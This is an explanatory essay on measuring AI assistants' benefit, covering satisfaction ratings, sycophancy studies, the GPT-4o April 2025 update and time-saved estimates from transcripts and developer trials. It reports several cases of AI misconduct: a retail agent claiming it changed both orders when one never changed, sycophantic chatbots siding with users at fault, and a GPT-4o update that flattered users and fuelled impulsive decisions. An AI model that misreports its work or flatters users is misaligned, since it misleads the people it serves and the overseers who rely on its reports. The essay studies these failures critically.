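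The researchers took their tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve retail and airline customers by working on a database. A program checks whether the database ends up in the right state. For some retail tasks, a language model also checks part of the result, but this changed few outcomes. In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to purple, size small, v-neck and polyester. The agent reported that it had made both changes, but one order never changed. The customer ended the chat satisfied, and three human raters gave it an average of 5.5 out of 7.

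The main test covered 25 agents, built on 14 models from six providers, and produced about 3,700 transcripts. Four evaluators, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, used a rubric to score whether the agent had followed company policy and resolved the request. They could see the task and the agent's tool calls (the commands it sent to the database). The researchers also ran a satisfaction-only evaluator, which saw only the words the customer would see and rated how the chat felt. The three human raters scored 150 transcripts without knowing which tasks had succeeded. They agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's α, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.79).

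| Who rated the conversation | Failure rate among conversations rated satisfied | Failure rate among all conversations | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.44 |
| Satisfaction-only evaluator | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |
| Evaluator with the task and tool calls | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |

The conversations that the panel liked had failed about as often as the rest. The panel's satisfaction ratings were slightly worse than guessing at separating failed conversations from successful ones (AUC 0.44), though the difference could easily be chance. Its ratings of helpfulness, clarity, respect and willingness to return did no better. Yet the two evaluators that the researchers compared with the panel reproduced its satisfaction ratings well, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.83. A company that had checked its evaluator only against the panel would have concluded that the evaluator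 worked.

The evaluator that was given the task and tool calls was much better at ranking whole agents. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the agents' success rates, so it had good *ranking validity*, meaning it put them in roughly the right order. It scored the worse agent higher in fewer than 1% of pairs whose success rates differed by at least ten percentage points, but in 31% of closer pairs (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 50%, where 50% is chance). A company faces a close pair when it compares this month's version of its agent with last month's.

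Some of that 31% may not be due to evaluator error. Most of the agents' success rates have a standard error of three or four percentage points, so a gap of less than ten points between two agents could be due to chance. For many of these pairs, the task results can't establish which agent is better either.

Bodhwani and colleagues had tested some agents with six types of simulated customer, from cooperative to rude, and they used human ratings to try to correct the evaluator's bias for each type. The correction raised the scores' correlation with success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data they had fitted it to. On customer types left out of the fitting, the correlation was 0.68, lower than before the correction. Averaging the scores of all four evaluators didn't help with close pairs, because the evaluators tended to make the same mistakes. Declining to rank a pair when the gap in scores was within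 the noise cut the error rate to 14.8%, but left more than half of the close pairs undecided.

They propose finding out where the evaluator works and using it only there. A company would run an occasional audit on tasks with checkable results, then rely on the cheap evaluator between audits. It would repeat the audit after changing the evaluator, the simulated customers or the range of agents, or when the agents being compared were too close to tell apart. It could also check, at no cost, whether each conversation had finished. In the main test, this check would have caught only 3.5% of failures, because almost all the failed conversations ended normally.

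This is sensible advice for bookings and refunds, but it is harder to follow when an assistant advises someone about a career or a marriage, because no program can check the result.

### How far the GAUGE result reaches

In 23 of the 40 conversations with satisfied customers (57.5%), the customer's problem remained unsolved. This does not establish that more than half of satisfied customers in general leave without a solution, because a standard 95% interval runs from about 42% to 71% and the sample had an unusually large share of failures. Bodhwani and colleagues' breakdown suggests that the 150 transcripts came from 12 set-ups of a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had deliberately weakened four of these set-ups, for example by cutting the conversation off after six steps.

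The set-up with the six-step limit never completed a task, yet the panel gave it 4.64 out of 7, a higher score than it gave seven of the eight working set-ups. A real customer would probably notice if the chat stopped before the agent had done anything.

The panel's instructions matter even more, because raters were told to judge "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. So they were trying to ignore whether the agent had succeeded. The raters also had no order of their own at stake, and the simulated customers would never receive a parcel. A real customer surveyed a week later would know about the T-shirt. Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar gap when they used another company's model to simulate the customer, but that doesn't show how real customers would respond.

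They conclude that satisfaction carries essentially no information about success, but their own data on whole agents suggest that this is too strong. When two agents' success rates differed by at least ten points, the satisfaction-only evaluator preferred the worse agent in only about 10% of pairs, presumably because weak agents annoy people as well as failing them.

They also conclude that an evaluator's reliability depends on the evidence it can see and not on how capable it is. The jump in AUC from 0.49 to 0.73 fits that view, but the two evaluators also answered different questions. One rated how the chat felt, and the other judged whether the agent had resolved the request. Asking an evaluator about success while showing it only the words would separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the question.

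If a failure doesn't show in a conversation, people's satisfaction with the conversation won't reveal it. An evaluator can also agree with people's satisfaction without being a valid measure of whether they got what they came for. A set of maths tutoring conversations illustrates both points. The answer was wrong in 12 of the 31 conversations with high human ratings. One conversation rated 10 out of 10 was about how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor worked out that each player makes 30 passes, which gives 330, but then gave the total as 165.

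### Approval that comes from flattery

The T-shirt customer was satisfied because he didn't know about the mistake. When a response is sycophantic, the flaw itself can be what pleases the user.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three randomised experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

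After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the other one, a difference of roughly one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher. If a company had compared these two chatbots, the sycophantic one would have scored higher on both satisfaction and intended use, and an AI evaluator that predicted satisfaction perfectly would also have scored it higher.

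Whether the sycophantic advice did harm depends on who was at fault. Reddit users had judged who was at fault in the imagined disputes, but in the live chats the researchers had only the participant's account, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also lacked a neutral reply, so the gap in ratings could partly reflect a dislike of criticism. The main measures covered what people intended to do, not what they did. But because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, we can be fairly confident that the sycophantic replies both raised approval and made people less willing to make amends.

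Sycophancy was common in the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues examined, which date from around the time of GPT-4o. These models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and sided with the user in 51% of disputes where the consensus on Reddit was that the user was at fault. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has since fallen from one generation of its models to the next, but not to zero.

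*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for related problems in real use. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 check about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that they could lead someone to believe false things, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. They call this *disempowerment potential*, because a transcript rarely shows whether any harm followed. Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

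The researchers also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated. For all three types of problem, conversations with moderate or severe potential for that problem received a thumbs-up more often than average. For value judgements and actions, the rate was below average when the user seemed to have acted on the conversation. Some people regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, with one commenting that "it wasn't me".

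Approval stayed high even after people had acted on false beliefs, so asking users again later may not fix a company's satisfaction scores. Someone who sent the wrong message or received the wrong T-shirt will often find out, but someone who now believes in a conspiracy may remain grateful to the assistant that confirmed it.

This is observational evidence from people who chose to leave feedback. People who look for validation may give higher ratings whatever the assistant does. An AI evaluator assigned the labels, though Anthropic checked it against human labels. The only signs that someone had acted were remarks in the conversation. The results are at least consistent with the experiments on flattering advice.

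Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*. Companies train these models to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then use them to train assistants. The one they tested had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it still sometimes preferred the answer with more disempowerment potential.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned how approval can mislead when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

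In one stage of training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several *reward signals*, and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring answers. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. The standard evaluations mostly looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users received the new version, and those users seemed to like it. These tests use ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results,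 and later called this the wrong decision.

If users enjoy being agreed with, a model's agreement can raise their ratings, their preference for the new version and their use of it all at once. Favourable results on these measures may therefore not be independent reasons to release the model.

We shouldn't attribute the model's sycophancy to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. OpenAI changed several things together, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not publish the results of the A/B tests, so outsiders don't know how strongly users preferred the update. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was watching when it recognised the problem over the following weekend. What people say about a product after several days can be more informative than how they rate a single answer. In its first statement,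 quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release. It also said it would hold back a model because of testers' concerns, even if the A/B tests looked good.

### When satisfaction is part of the benefit

One can reasonably object that all this treats satisfaction as a mere stand-in for benefit, when it is often part of the benefit. Someone who asks for a bedtime story, a joke or a kind word after a bad day has no database entry for a program to check. Whether she enjoyed the answer or felt better for it is most of what matters. If E is the user's experience and R is the practical result, we can split the benefit into two parts:

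B = (E with assistant − E without) + (R with assistant − R without)

For a bedtime story, nearly all the benefit is in the first bracket. For a tax form, it is nearly all in the second.

Several researchers who criticise satisfaction scores accept some version of this. Cheng and colleagues note that people get real value from seeing themselves as good and having others confirm it. Bodhwani and colleagues think satisfaction is a valid measure of experience and recommend recording it alongside success. Sharma and colleagues allow that people may sometimes want to defer to an assistant, and don't consider deference harmful in itself. Tastes also differ, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

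An assistant can please a user without doing the task worse. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) simulated 9,000 conversations about booking hotels and restaurants. Some agents adapted their style to the personality the customer showed during the conversation. AI evaluators picked the adaptive agent as the one the customer would prefer in 60% of comparisons, and the ordinary agent in 35%. The adaptive agent also met customers' requirements slightly better, scoring 4.53 out of 5 compared with 4.41, though it scored lower for truthfulness, at 4.61 compared with 4.71.

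When the researchers instead told the agent the customer's personality, successful restaurant bookings rose from 78.1% to 82.8%, while successful hotel bookings fell from 91.5% to 88.9%. They suggest that taste matters more in choosing a restaurant, which gives the agent more room to adapt. No real diners took part, so the satisfaction figures are again onlookers' judgements.

Even for a bedtime story, though, a thumbs-up rates only the experience with the assistant, not what would have happened without it. A child might have enjoyed a library book just as much. And if the user's own experience is the benefit, the best evidence about it comes from the user. This supports relying on users' own ratings much more than on an evaluator that guesses their feelings from a transcript. The best model at Trendyol made such guesses with a kappa of 0.27.

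Many conversations involve both parts of the benefit. A woman who has argued with her sister may want comfort and also need to hear that she should apologise. If the assistant only comforts her, she may feel better that evening and give it a thumbs-up, but still not be speaking to her sister a month later. Her rating would not reflect that later outcome.

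## Estimating time saved from conversation records

Time saved seems easier to measure than satisfaction because it comes in minutes and doesn't depend on what the user thought of the conversation. It also fits the definition of user benefit. But calculating it requires knowing how long the task would have taken without the assistant, which nobody recorded. Anthropic and METR have both used AI evaluators to estimate that time from transcripts.

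### Two ways to fill in the same ratio

Let t₀ be the time a task would take without AI and t₁ the time it takes with AI. Researchers report either the share of time saved, s, or the *time savings factor*, f:

s = 1 − t₁/t₀

f = t₀/t₁ = 1/(1 − s)

A time saving of 50% is a speedup by a factor of 2, and a saving of 84% is a factor of 6.25. The factor climbs steeply when the time with AI is small. If a task would have taken 90 minutes by hand, cutting the time with AI from 12 minutes to 6 raises the saving only from 87% to 93% but doubles the factor from 7.5 to 15. Neither the percentage nor the factor measures how many minutes the user gained. For example, saving 84% of a five-minute task frees up about four minutes.

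Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) covers 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service. For each conversation, Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional would need for the same tasks, assuming they had the right skills, background information and tools. It also estimated how many minutes the user had spent, based on factors such as the number of messages and realistic reading and typing speeds.

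By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 1.4 hours on average without AI, and the median conversation saved 84% of the time. Savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports. At the extreme, Claude estimated that users took 11 minutes to develop curriculum materials that would have taken 4.5 hours without AI, about 25 times as long.

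In February 2026, METR tried a similar method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January. To estimate t₁, METR divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person had typed at least one message. Each window counted only once, even if the person was working in several sessions at the same time.

To estimate t₀, METR first had GPT-4o condense the transcripts while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful parts. METR instructed it to exclude failed or abandoned work, agent setup, and fixes for trivial bugs that the agent had introduced. These exclusions are sensible because an engineer working by hand would have had no agents to set up.

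METR calculated a time-savings factor for each person on each day. The seven people's overall factors ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, or from about 1.5 to 13 after allowing for variation between days. The wider range corresponds to time savings of 33% to 92%.

Counting windows is better than guessing from the text, but it is crude. Suppose a programmer sends a message at 10:01, reads the new code in her editor for 45 minutes, and sends another message at 10:52. METR's method counts only 20 minutes of work, which makes the factor too high. It also counts 10 minutes for someone who types one quick instruction and goes to lunch, which makes the factor too low.

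### What the validation tested

Anthropic checked Claude's estimates in two ways. First, it reworded the question, for example by replacing "skilled professional" with "employee with appropriate skills", and tested each version on 1,800 conversations. Estimates from the different wordings correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale, where a twofold error counts the same for a ten-minute task as for a ten-hour one.

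This shows only that the estimates are reliable in the narrow sense. If every wording produced a t₀ twice the true value, the correlations would be just as high, but a reported saving of 84% would really be 68%.

The second check used 1,000 tickets from open-source software projects. A ticket is a short written request for work such as a bug fix. For each ticket, the developers had recorded their advance estimate of how long the work would take and the time it took.

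| Who estimated | Spearman correlation with tracked time | Log correlation with tracked time |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten tickets with their times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude did respectably, given that it saw only each ticket's title and description while the developers knew the code. Anthropic concludes that Claude's estimates are "only slightly worse" than the developers' own. That is a fair description of how well Claude ranked the tasks, but it overstates how well Claude estimated their length. Based on the squared log correlations, the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in log task length, and Claude's account for about 21%.

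Claude also overestimated how long short tasks take and underestimated how long long ones take. If it estimates 40 minutes for a task that takes 20 minutes without AI, and the user spends 10 minutes on it with AI, the estimated saving is 75% when the true saving is 50%.

The more basic limitation is that the tickets test whether Claude can estimate how long a task takes, not how much time AI saves on it. Each ticket has only one tracked time, so it can't be used to compare working with and without AI. Claude could estimate every ticket perfectly and still be badly wrong about savings if it misjudged how long users spend working with it. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no real-world data to validate the estimates for its conversations.

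Models may be poor judges of elapsed time. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), models overestimated how long they would take on multi-step tasks by a factor of five to ten. Estimating a user's time from a transcript is a different problem, so the errors may be smaller, or models may underestimate instead.

METR compared its evaluator's estimates with 34 human estimates. Four staff members made 26 of these from their own transcripts, and one made the other eight from the resulting code changes and issues. The log correlation was 0.83, and the evaluator's estimates were usually within a factor of two to three of the human ones, though some were further off.

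METR's 0.83 measures how closely its evaluator matched other estimates. METR compares it with the developers' lower 0.67 in Anthropic's test, which measures how well they predicted a tracked time. Someone who has just watched an agent finish a task may misjudge how long it would have taken by hand, and an evaluator looking at the finished code may misjudge it in the same way, so the two could agree and both be wrong. METR also found that lines of code accounted for about 46% of the daily variation in one person's estimated time, which at least ties the estimates to something he produced.

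An error of two to three times is large for this purpose. If the evaluator is off by a factor of three in either direction, a reported factor of 4 could really be anywhere from 1.3 to 12. Errors in both directions partly cancel over many transcripts, but METR's evaluator gave the longer estimate in most of the 34 cases. METR claims only that the method should distinguish worlds in which people work at 1, 10 or 100 times their unaided speed.

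Newer models may not help much with this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, adapted METR's method to 7,524 accepted code changes in the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The three evaluators, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed almost perfectly on which changes would take longer, with log correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. But for the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. In a test on 20 changes, giving the evaluators more time to reason altered the median estimate by about 10%.

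The evaluators seem to agree on what makes programming work take longer, but not on how many hours it takes. Code shows how complicated a change is, but only records of how long people took to do similar work by hand could establish the number of hours.

### Checking, skill and silence

Suppose a property lawyer asks an assistant to summarise a long lease for a client. An evaluator reads the conversation and estimates that a competent professional would have needed 90 minutes alone and that the lawyer spent 12 minutes with the assistant, a saving of 87%. But the lawyer reads leases every week and would have finished in 60 minutes. She also spent 35 minutes checking the summary against the lease after closing the chat.

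| | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Saved | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's estimate | 90 | 12 | 87% | 7.5 |
| Corrected for her speed | 60 | 12 | 80% | 5.0 |
| Corrected for her checking | 90 | 47 | 48% | 1.9 |
| Corrected for both | 60 | 47 | 22% | 1.3 |

She saved 13 minutes, not 78. The checking matters most because t₁ was initially so small that omitting anything from it changes the ratio a great deal. If checking the summary had taken 50 minutes, she would have lost time by using the assistant.

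Anthropic's instructions ask Claude to allow for time that users spend outside the chat on tasks such as running code, but Claude can only guess at that time. Anthropic says its approach doesn't account for the work of refining an answer or continuing in another session, and suggests this may be one reason why randomised trials have typically found smaller time savings.

Managing the AI also takes time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI systems grew from 10% of interactive sessions at Anthropic in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. METR's method accounts for this work correctly when it happens inside Claude Code, because the typing counts toward the time spent with AI (t₁) and the evaluator is supposed to add nothing to the estimated time without it (t₀). Without that instruction, an evaluator could count the overhead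 as useful work and overstate the time saved.

METR expects estimates to overstate the time its own staff save because, like the lawyer, they tend to work on what they specialise in and so finish sooner than a generic experienced engineer would. For other people, estimates of time saved can be too low. A tenant reading her first lease, for example, might need three hours rather than the estimated 90 minutes.

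Some users couldn't have done the task without AI. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) analysed a million Claude.ai conversations from November 2025, and Claude judged that users could have done the task alone in 88% of them. In the other 12%, it's unclear what the user's "time without AI" would mean. The time a professional would take might indicate the cost of hiring one, but a user who would never have hired anyone didn't save that amount.

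An evaluator also has to decide whether the work succeeded, and users often don't say. METR instructs the evaluator to treat a user who moves to a new topic without complaint as satisfied with the previous result. This is usually reasonable, because satisfied users don't always say so. But a programmer might also move on because she has given up and plans to write the code herself.

The evaluator was instructed to count no time saved if the agent failed and the user then left. But METR found that the evaluator tended to assume success unless the user had objected. It also read each transcript in isolation, so it could miss that a user had started a new session to retry a failed task, or that a later session had undone earlier work. If a quarter of the time credited to someone with a factor of 4 was for failed work, the factor should have been 3.

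At the end of a few working days, METR asked several staff members how many times faster Claude Code had made them. Every answer was below the evaluator's estimate for that person, and most were below the estimate's 90% confidence interval. The staff were also guessing, but they knew how much checking they had done and which results they had thrown away.

### Work that nobody would have done by hand

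The METR employee with the highest factor used Claude Code for an average of 11.3 hours a day on 26 days in January. Multiplying those hours by his factor of 11.6 gives about 3,400 hours of unaided work, or more than a year and a half of full-time employment, in one month. He often had ten or more sessions open and let some agents run for hours, so he may well have produced an unusual amount, but it seems much less likely that he would have done all of it by hand without Claude Code.

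One of his sessions had a factor of 196. He sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification, and the evaluator estimated the work would take an engineer 785 minutes, or about 13 hours. Without AI, he might have compared two or three of the tools, or picked one that a colleague recommended.

METR calls a task a *Cadillac task* if a person does it only because AI has made it quick and it adds much less value than the time savings suggest. Someone who wouldn't spend 13 hours on a comparison but will spend four minutes on it must value it at between four minutes and 13 hours of their time, but the time savings factor counts all 13 hours.

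Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe how one of them started building personal apps with Claude Code once a single request could produce a working one. Work that would have taken him months now took minutes, but he had done almost no personal programming before, which suggests that the apps had never been worth much to him. Their paper, *Formal Uplift*, shows that for tasks like this the time apparently saved can exceed the true gain by an arbitrarily large factor.

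Work that wouldn't have happened without AI seems to be common. One METR employee said that 3.5 of the eight code changes they had estimated were of this kind, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time. METR also cites an internal Anthropic survey that put the share at 27% of Claude-assisted work. If 47% of the credited time were for tasks with no value, a factor of 4 would shrink to about 2.1. That is too pessimistic, since people presumably get something out of tasks they choose to do, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the value of the extra tasks.

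An outside analysis by Epoch AI shows the same problem. The evaluators estimated that on about 8% of the days when Codex's core contributors were active in the second quarter of 2026, their work would have taken at least 24 hours by hand. Epoch AI treats its figures only as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

Anthropic suggests using Claude's estimates to compare tasks and track changes over time. This would be safe enough if the biases stayed constant, but they may not. As agents improve, people hand over larger tasks that they would not have attempted before, so the time savings factor can rise much faster than the benefit. A better measure would include value as well as speed. METR (2026) has begun to ask about both in a survey of people who use AI at work.

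### From a task to a working day

Transcripts also leave out the work people do without AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code at a factor of 4, then four hours in meetings that AI doesn't speed up. Without AI, the same work would have taken 20 hours (16 of coding and four of meetings), so her factor for the whole eight-hour day is 20/8 = 2.5.

Even that is probably too high, because it assumes that she would have wanted to write just as much code without AI. Suppose that before she had Claude Code, she also spent four hours a day coding and four in meetings. AI would cut that coding to one hour and the day's work to five, so by this measure her factor is 8/5 = 1.6.

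METR (2026) sets out the general relationship in *Task Substitution and Uplift*. If people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time sensibly, then under some further assumptions

factor on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ factor on new tasks

where the old tasks are the ones people did before AI and the new tasks are the ones they choose now. The gain in value depends on how well one kind of work can replace another. METR illustrates this with a formula in which the value of a day's work is the square root of one output multiplied by the other. If we apply that formula to the researcher, she produces four times as much code and has the same amount of meetings, so the value of her day doubles. The gain of 2 lies between 1.6 and 2.5.

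A transcript can only contain new tasks, meaning those people do once they have AI, so an evaluator working from transcripts always produces an estimate at the upper end of the range. The gap between the estimates for old and new tasks widens as the speed-up from AI grows. In METR's example, AI speeds up half the work by a factor of 5. The old tasks then go 67% faster and the new ones 200% faster, while value rises by 124%. METR notes that the rise in value might not fall between the two speed-ups in practice, for instance because people misjudge which tasks AI speeds up.

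People also choose AI for the tasks it suits. This can distort experiments in the opposite direction. In a more recent METR trial, between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI (METR, 2026). Those tasks would be missing from the trial, but they are the ones most likely to appear in transcripts.

Anthropic estimated what Claude's time savings would mean for the American economy. It matched conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves, and weighted the savings by how much time and pay go to each task. It calculated that labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year if everyone adopted current models over ten years.

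METR argues that weighting tasks by the ordinary mix of work in each job doesn't avoid the problem of new tasks, because each O*NET task covers many different pieces of work. "Translate documents", for example, could include both a contract that a worker had to translate anyway and a casual email that she would previously have skimmed with a dictionary. If Claude lets her translate such emails five times faster and she now translates dozens of them, the conversations will show a fivefold speed-up for translation, even if the contract takes as long as before.

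### Adjusting for failed tasks

Appel and colleagues revisited the 1.8-point estimate two months later and tried to allow for Claude's mistakes. They took the logarithm of the time savings factor for each O*NET task and multiplied it by the share of conversations about that task in which Claude had succeeded:

adjusted gain = p × ln(t₀/t₁)

where p is the success rate. The adjustment lowered the estimate from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year using Claude.ai conversations, and to 1.0 using the API, the interface through which businesses build Claude into their own software. When they also assumed that tasks within a job can't easily replace one another, so that the slow ones hold up the rest, the figures fell to 0.8 and 0.6.

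The unadjusted estimate of 1.8 points a year is not a fully independent confirmation of the earlier result, because the researchers chose a cutoff that reproduced it. The new sample had ten times as many conversations and included far more rare tasks. Counting all of them would have given about 5 points a year, but the researchers counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations. They point out that this cutoff is close to the minimum share in the first study, which makes it defensible, but the estimate evidently depends a lot on the cutoff chosen.

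The adjustment may also be too gentle. Average success on Claude.ai was 67%. Applied to a single task with a saving of 84%, the formula reduces the factor from 6.25 to about 3.4, which is still a saving of 71%. Now suppose someone has 100 tasks that would each take 90 minutes by hand. She tries the assistant on all of them, at 14.4 minutes each, and it fails on 33, which she then has to do herself:

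time with AI = 100 × 14.4 + 33 × 90 = 4,410 minutes

The 100 tasks would have taken her 9,000 minutes by hand, so she saves 51% and works about twice as fast. Appel and colleagues justify their formula by assuming that people use AI only for the parts of a task where it works. That assumption would suit an experienced user who knows those parts in advance, but others find out by trying. However, a failed attempt may produce something useful, and doing the task by hand would then take less than the full 90 minutes.

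The success rates are based on Claude's own judgments. For the API records, where the average success rate was 49%, Claude saw only one request and one reply. The researchers compared their evaluators with a human's ratings of a small set of conversations, and describe the evaluators as directionally accurate but not exact. If neither Claude nor the user noticed a wrong answer, it would count as a success, and the estimate would include the full time saving for that task.

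A success rate also doesn't measure time spent checking, although Appel and colleagues introduced the adjustment in response to the objection that workers have to validate what AI produces. The lawyer's lease summary was accurate, so it would count as a success, but the estimate would still omit her 35 minutes of checking and any time she spent verifying other accurate summaries.

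## What trials and output records show about productivity

An AI evaluator that estimates time saved has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. Researchers can measure this with a randomised trial, which randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI. Trials are expensive and require participants to do some of their work without AI. Output records, such as counts of code changes or software releases, cover far more people at little cost. But people choose when to start using AI, so researchers using these records still have to work out how much output would have changed without AI.

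Most of the recent evidence of both kinds concerns programmers, whose tools keep a dated record of almost everything they produce.

### METR's 2025 trial

Between February and June 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR with 16 developers. The developers listed 246 real pieces of work, such as bug fixes and new features, on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They logged their own time, including any revisions after another developer had reviewed the work. The trial estimated

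S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer), a time savings factor of 0.84. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

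The developers listed the tasks before the coin toss, so AI could not improve the result by leading them to write longer code or split one change into several. Either would raise a count of output without more work getting done.

The trial measured the effect of allowing developers to use AI, and they could choose not to use it. If they had used it only where it saved time, they could not have ended up slower, so they must have misjudged where it would help. The developers logged their own hours, which is a weakness. But since they thought AI was speeding them up, careless logging would more likely have hidden a slowdown than created one.

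This result is no longer a good estimate of what AI does for programmers. The sample was small, the tools are long out of date, and the developers were working on large, complicated projects they knew very well, where an assistant has less to add. Earlier experiments on small, self-contained tasks had found that people finished 21% to 56% faster with AI. The 56% figure came from a test in which developers wrote a very basic web server, which probably resembles a lot of the code in the models' training data. The finding about self-reports may hold for longer, because it depends on how well people can imagine working without AI, and better models don't obviously improve that.

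### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong with it. The trial had 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is clearly different from zero, and METR thinks both probably understate the true savings.

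The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR probably made this worse by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Others took part but held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. One said they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20 hours.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take two hours each with AI and 20 hours each without it. All ten would take her 56 hours by hand and 20 hours with AI, a saving of 64%. If she submits only the first eight to a trial, it will correctly show that AI saves no time on them, but applying that result to all her work would greatly underestimate the time saved.

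Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people gave up on the longest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it is. Other developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) examines how much the effect varied within the data METR collected. The overall speed-up was 6%. It was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. The estimate therefore depends on which tasks and people are included, but even the favourable cases fall far short of a doubling of speed. The effects for withheld tasks and for developers who did not take part could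 be more extreme than any in the sample.

METR considered several new designs. One was to assign each person to work with or without AI throughout. That would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but it would deter even more of those who don't want to give up AI. Another was to pay more for a shorter, more intensive experiment. A third was to give everyone the same task, and METR piloted a version of this in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

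Nobody has to give up AI in a comparison like this, so refusal is much less of a problem. But the 1.8 measures only how much better one assistant is than another. If Opus 4.6 had slowed people down, part of the improvement would only offset that slowdown.

### Following the work downstream

Writing code faster doesn't necessarily give people more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. Looking back a year made it less likely that the comparison group was already using AI privately.

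Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code written by 741% but releases by only 20%.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may take a while to find an audience, and the data don't show which.

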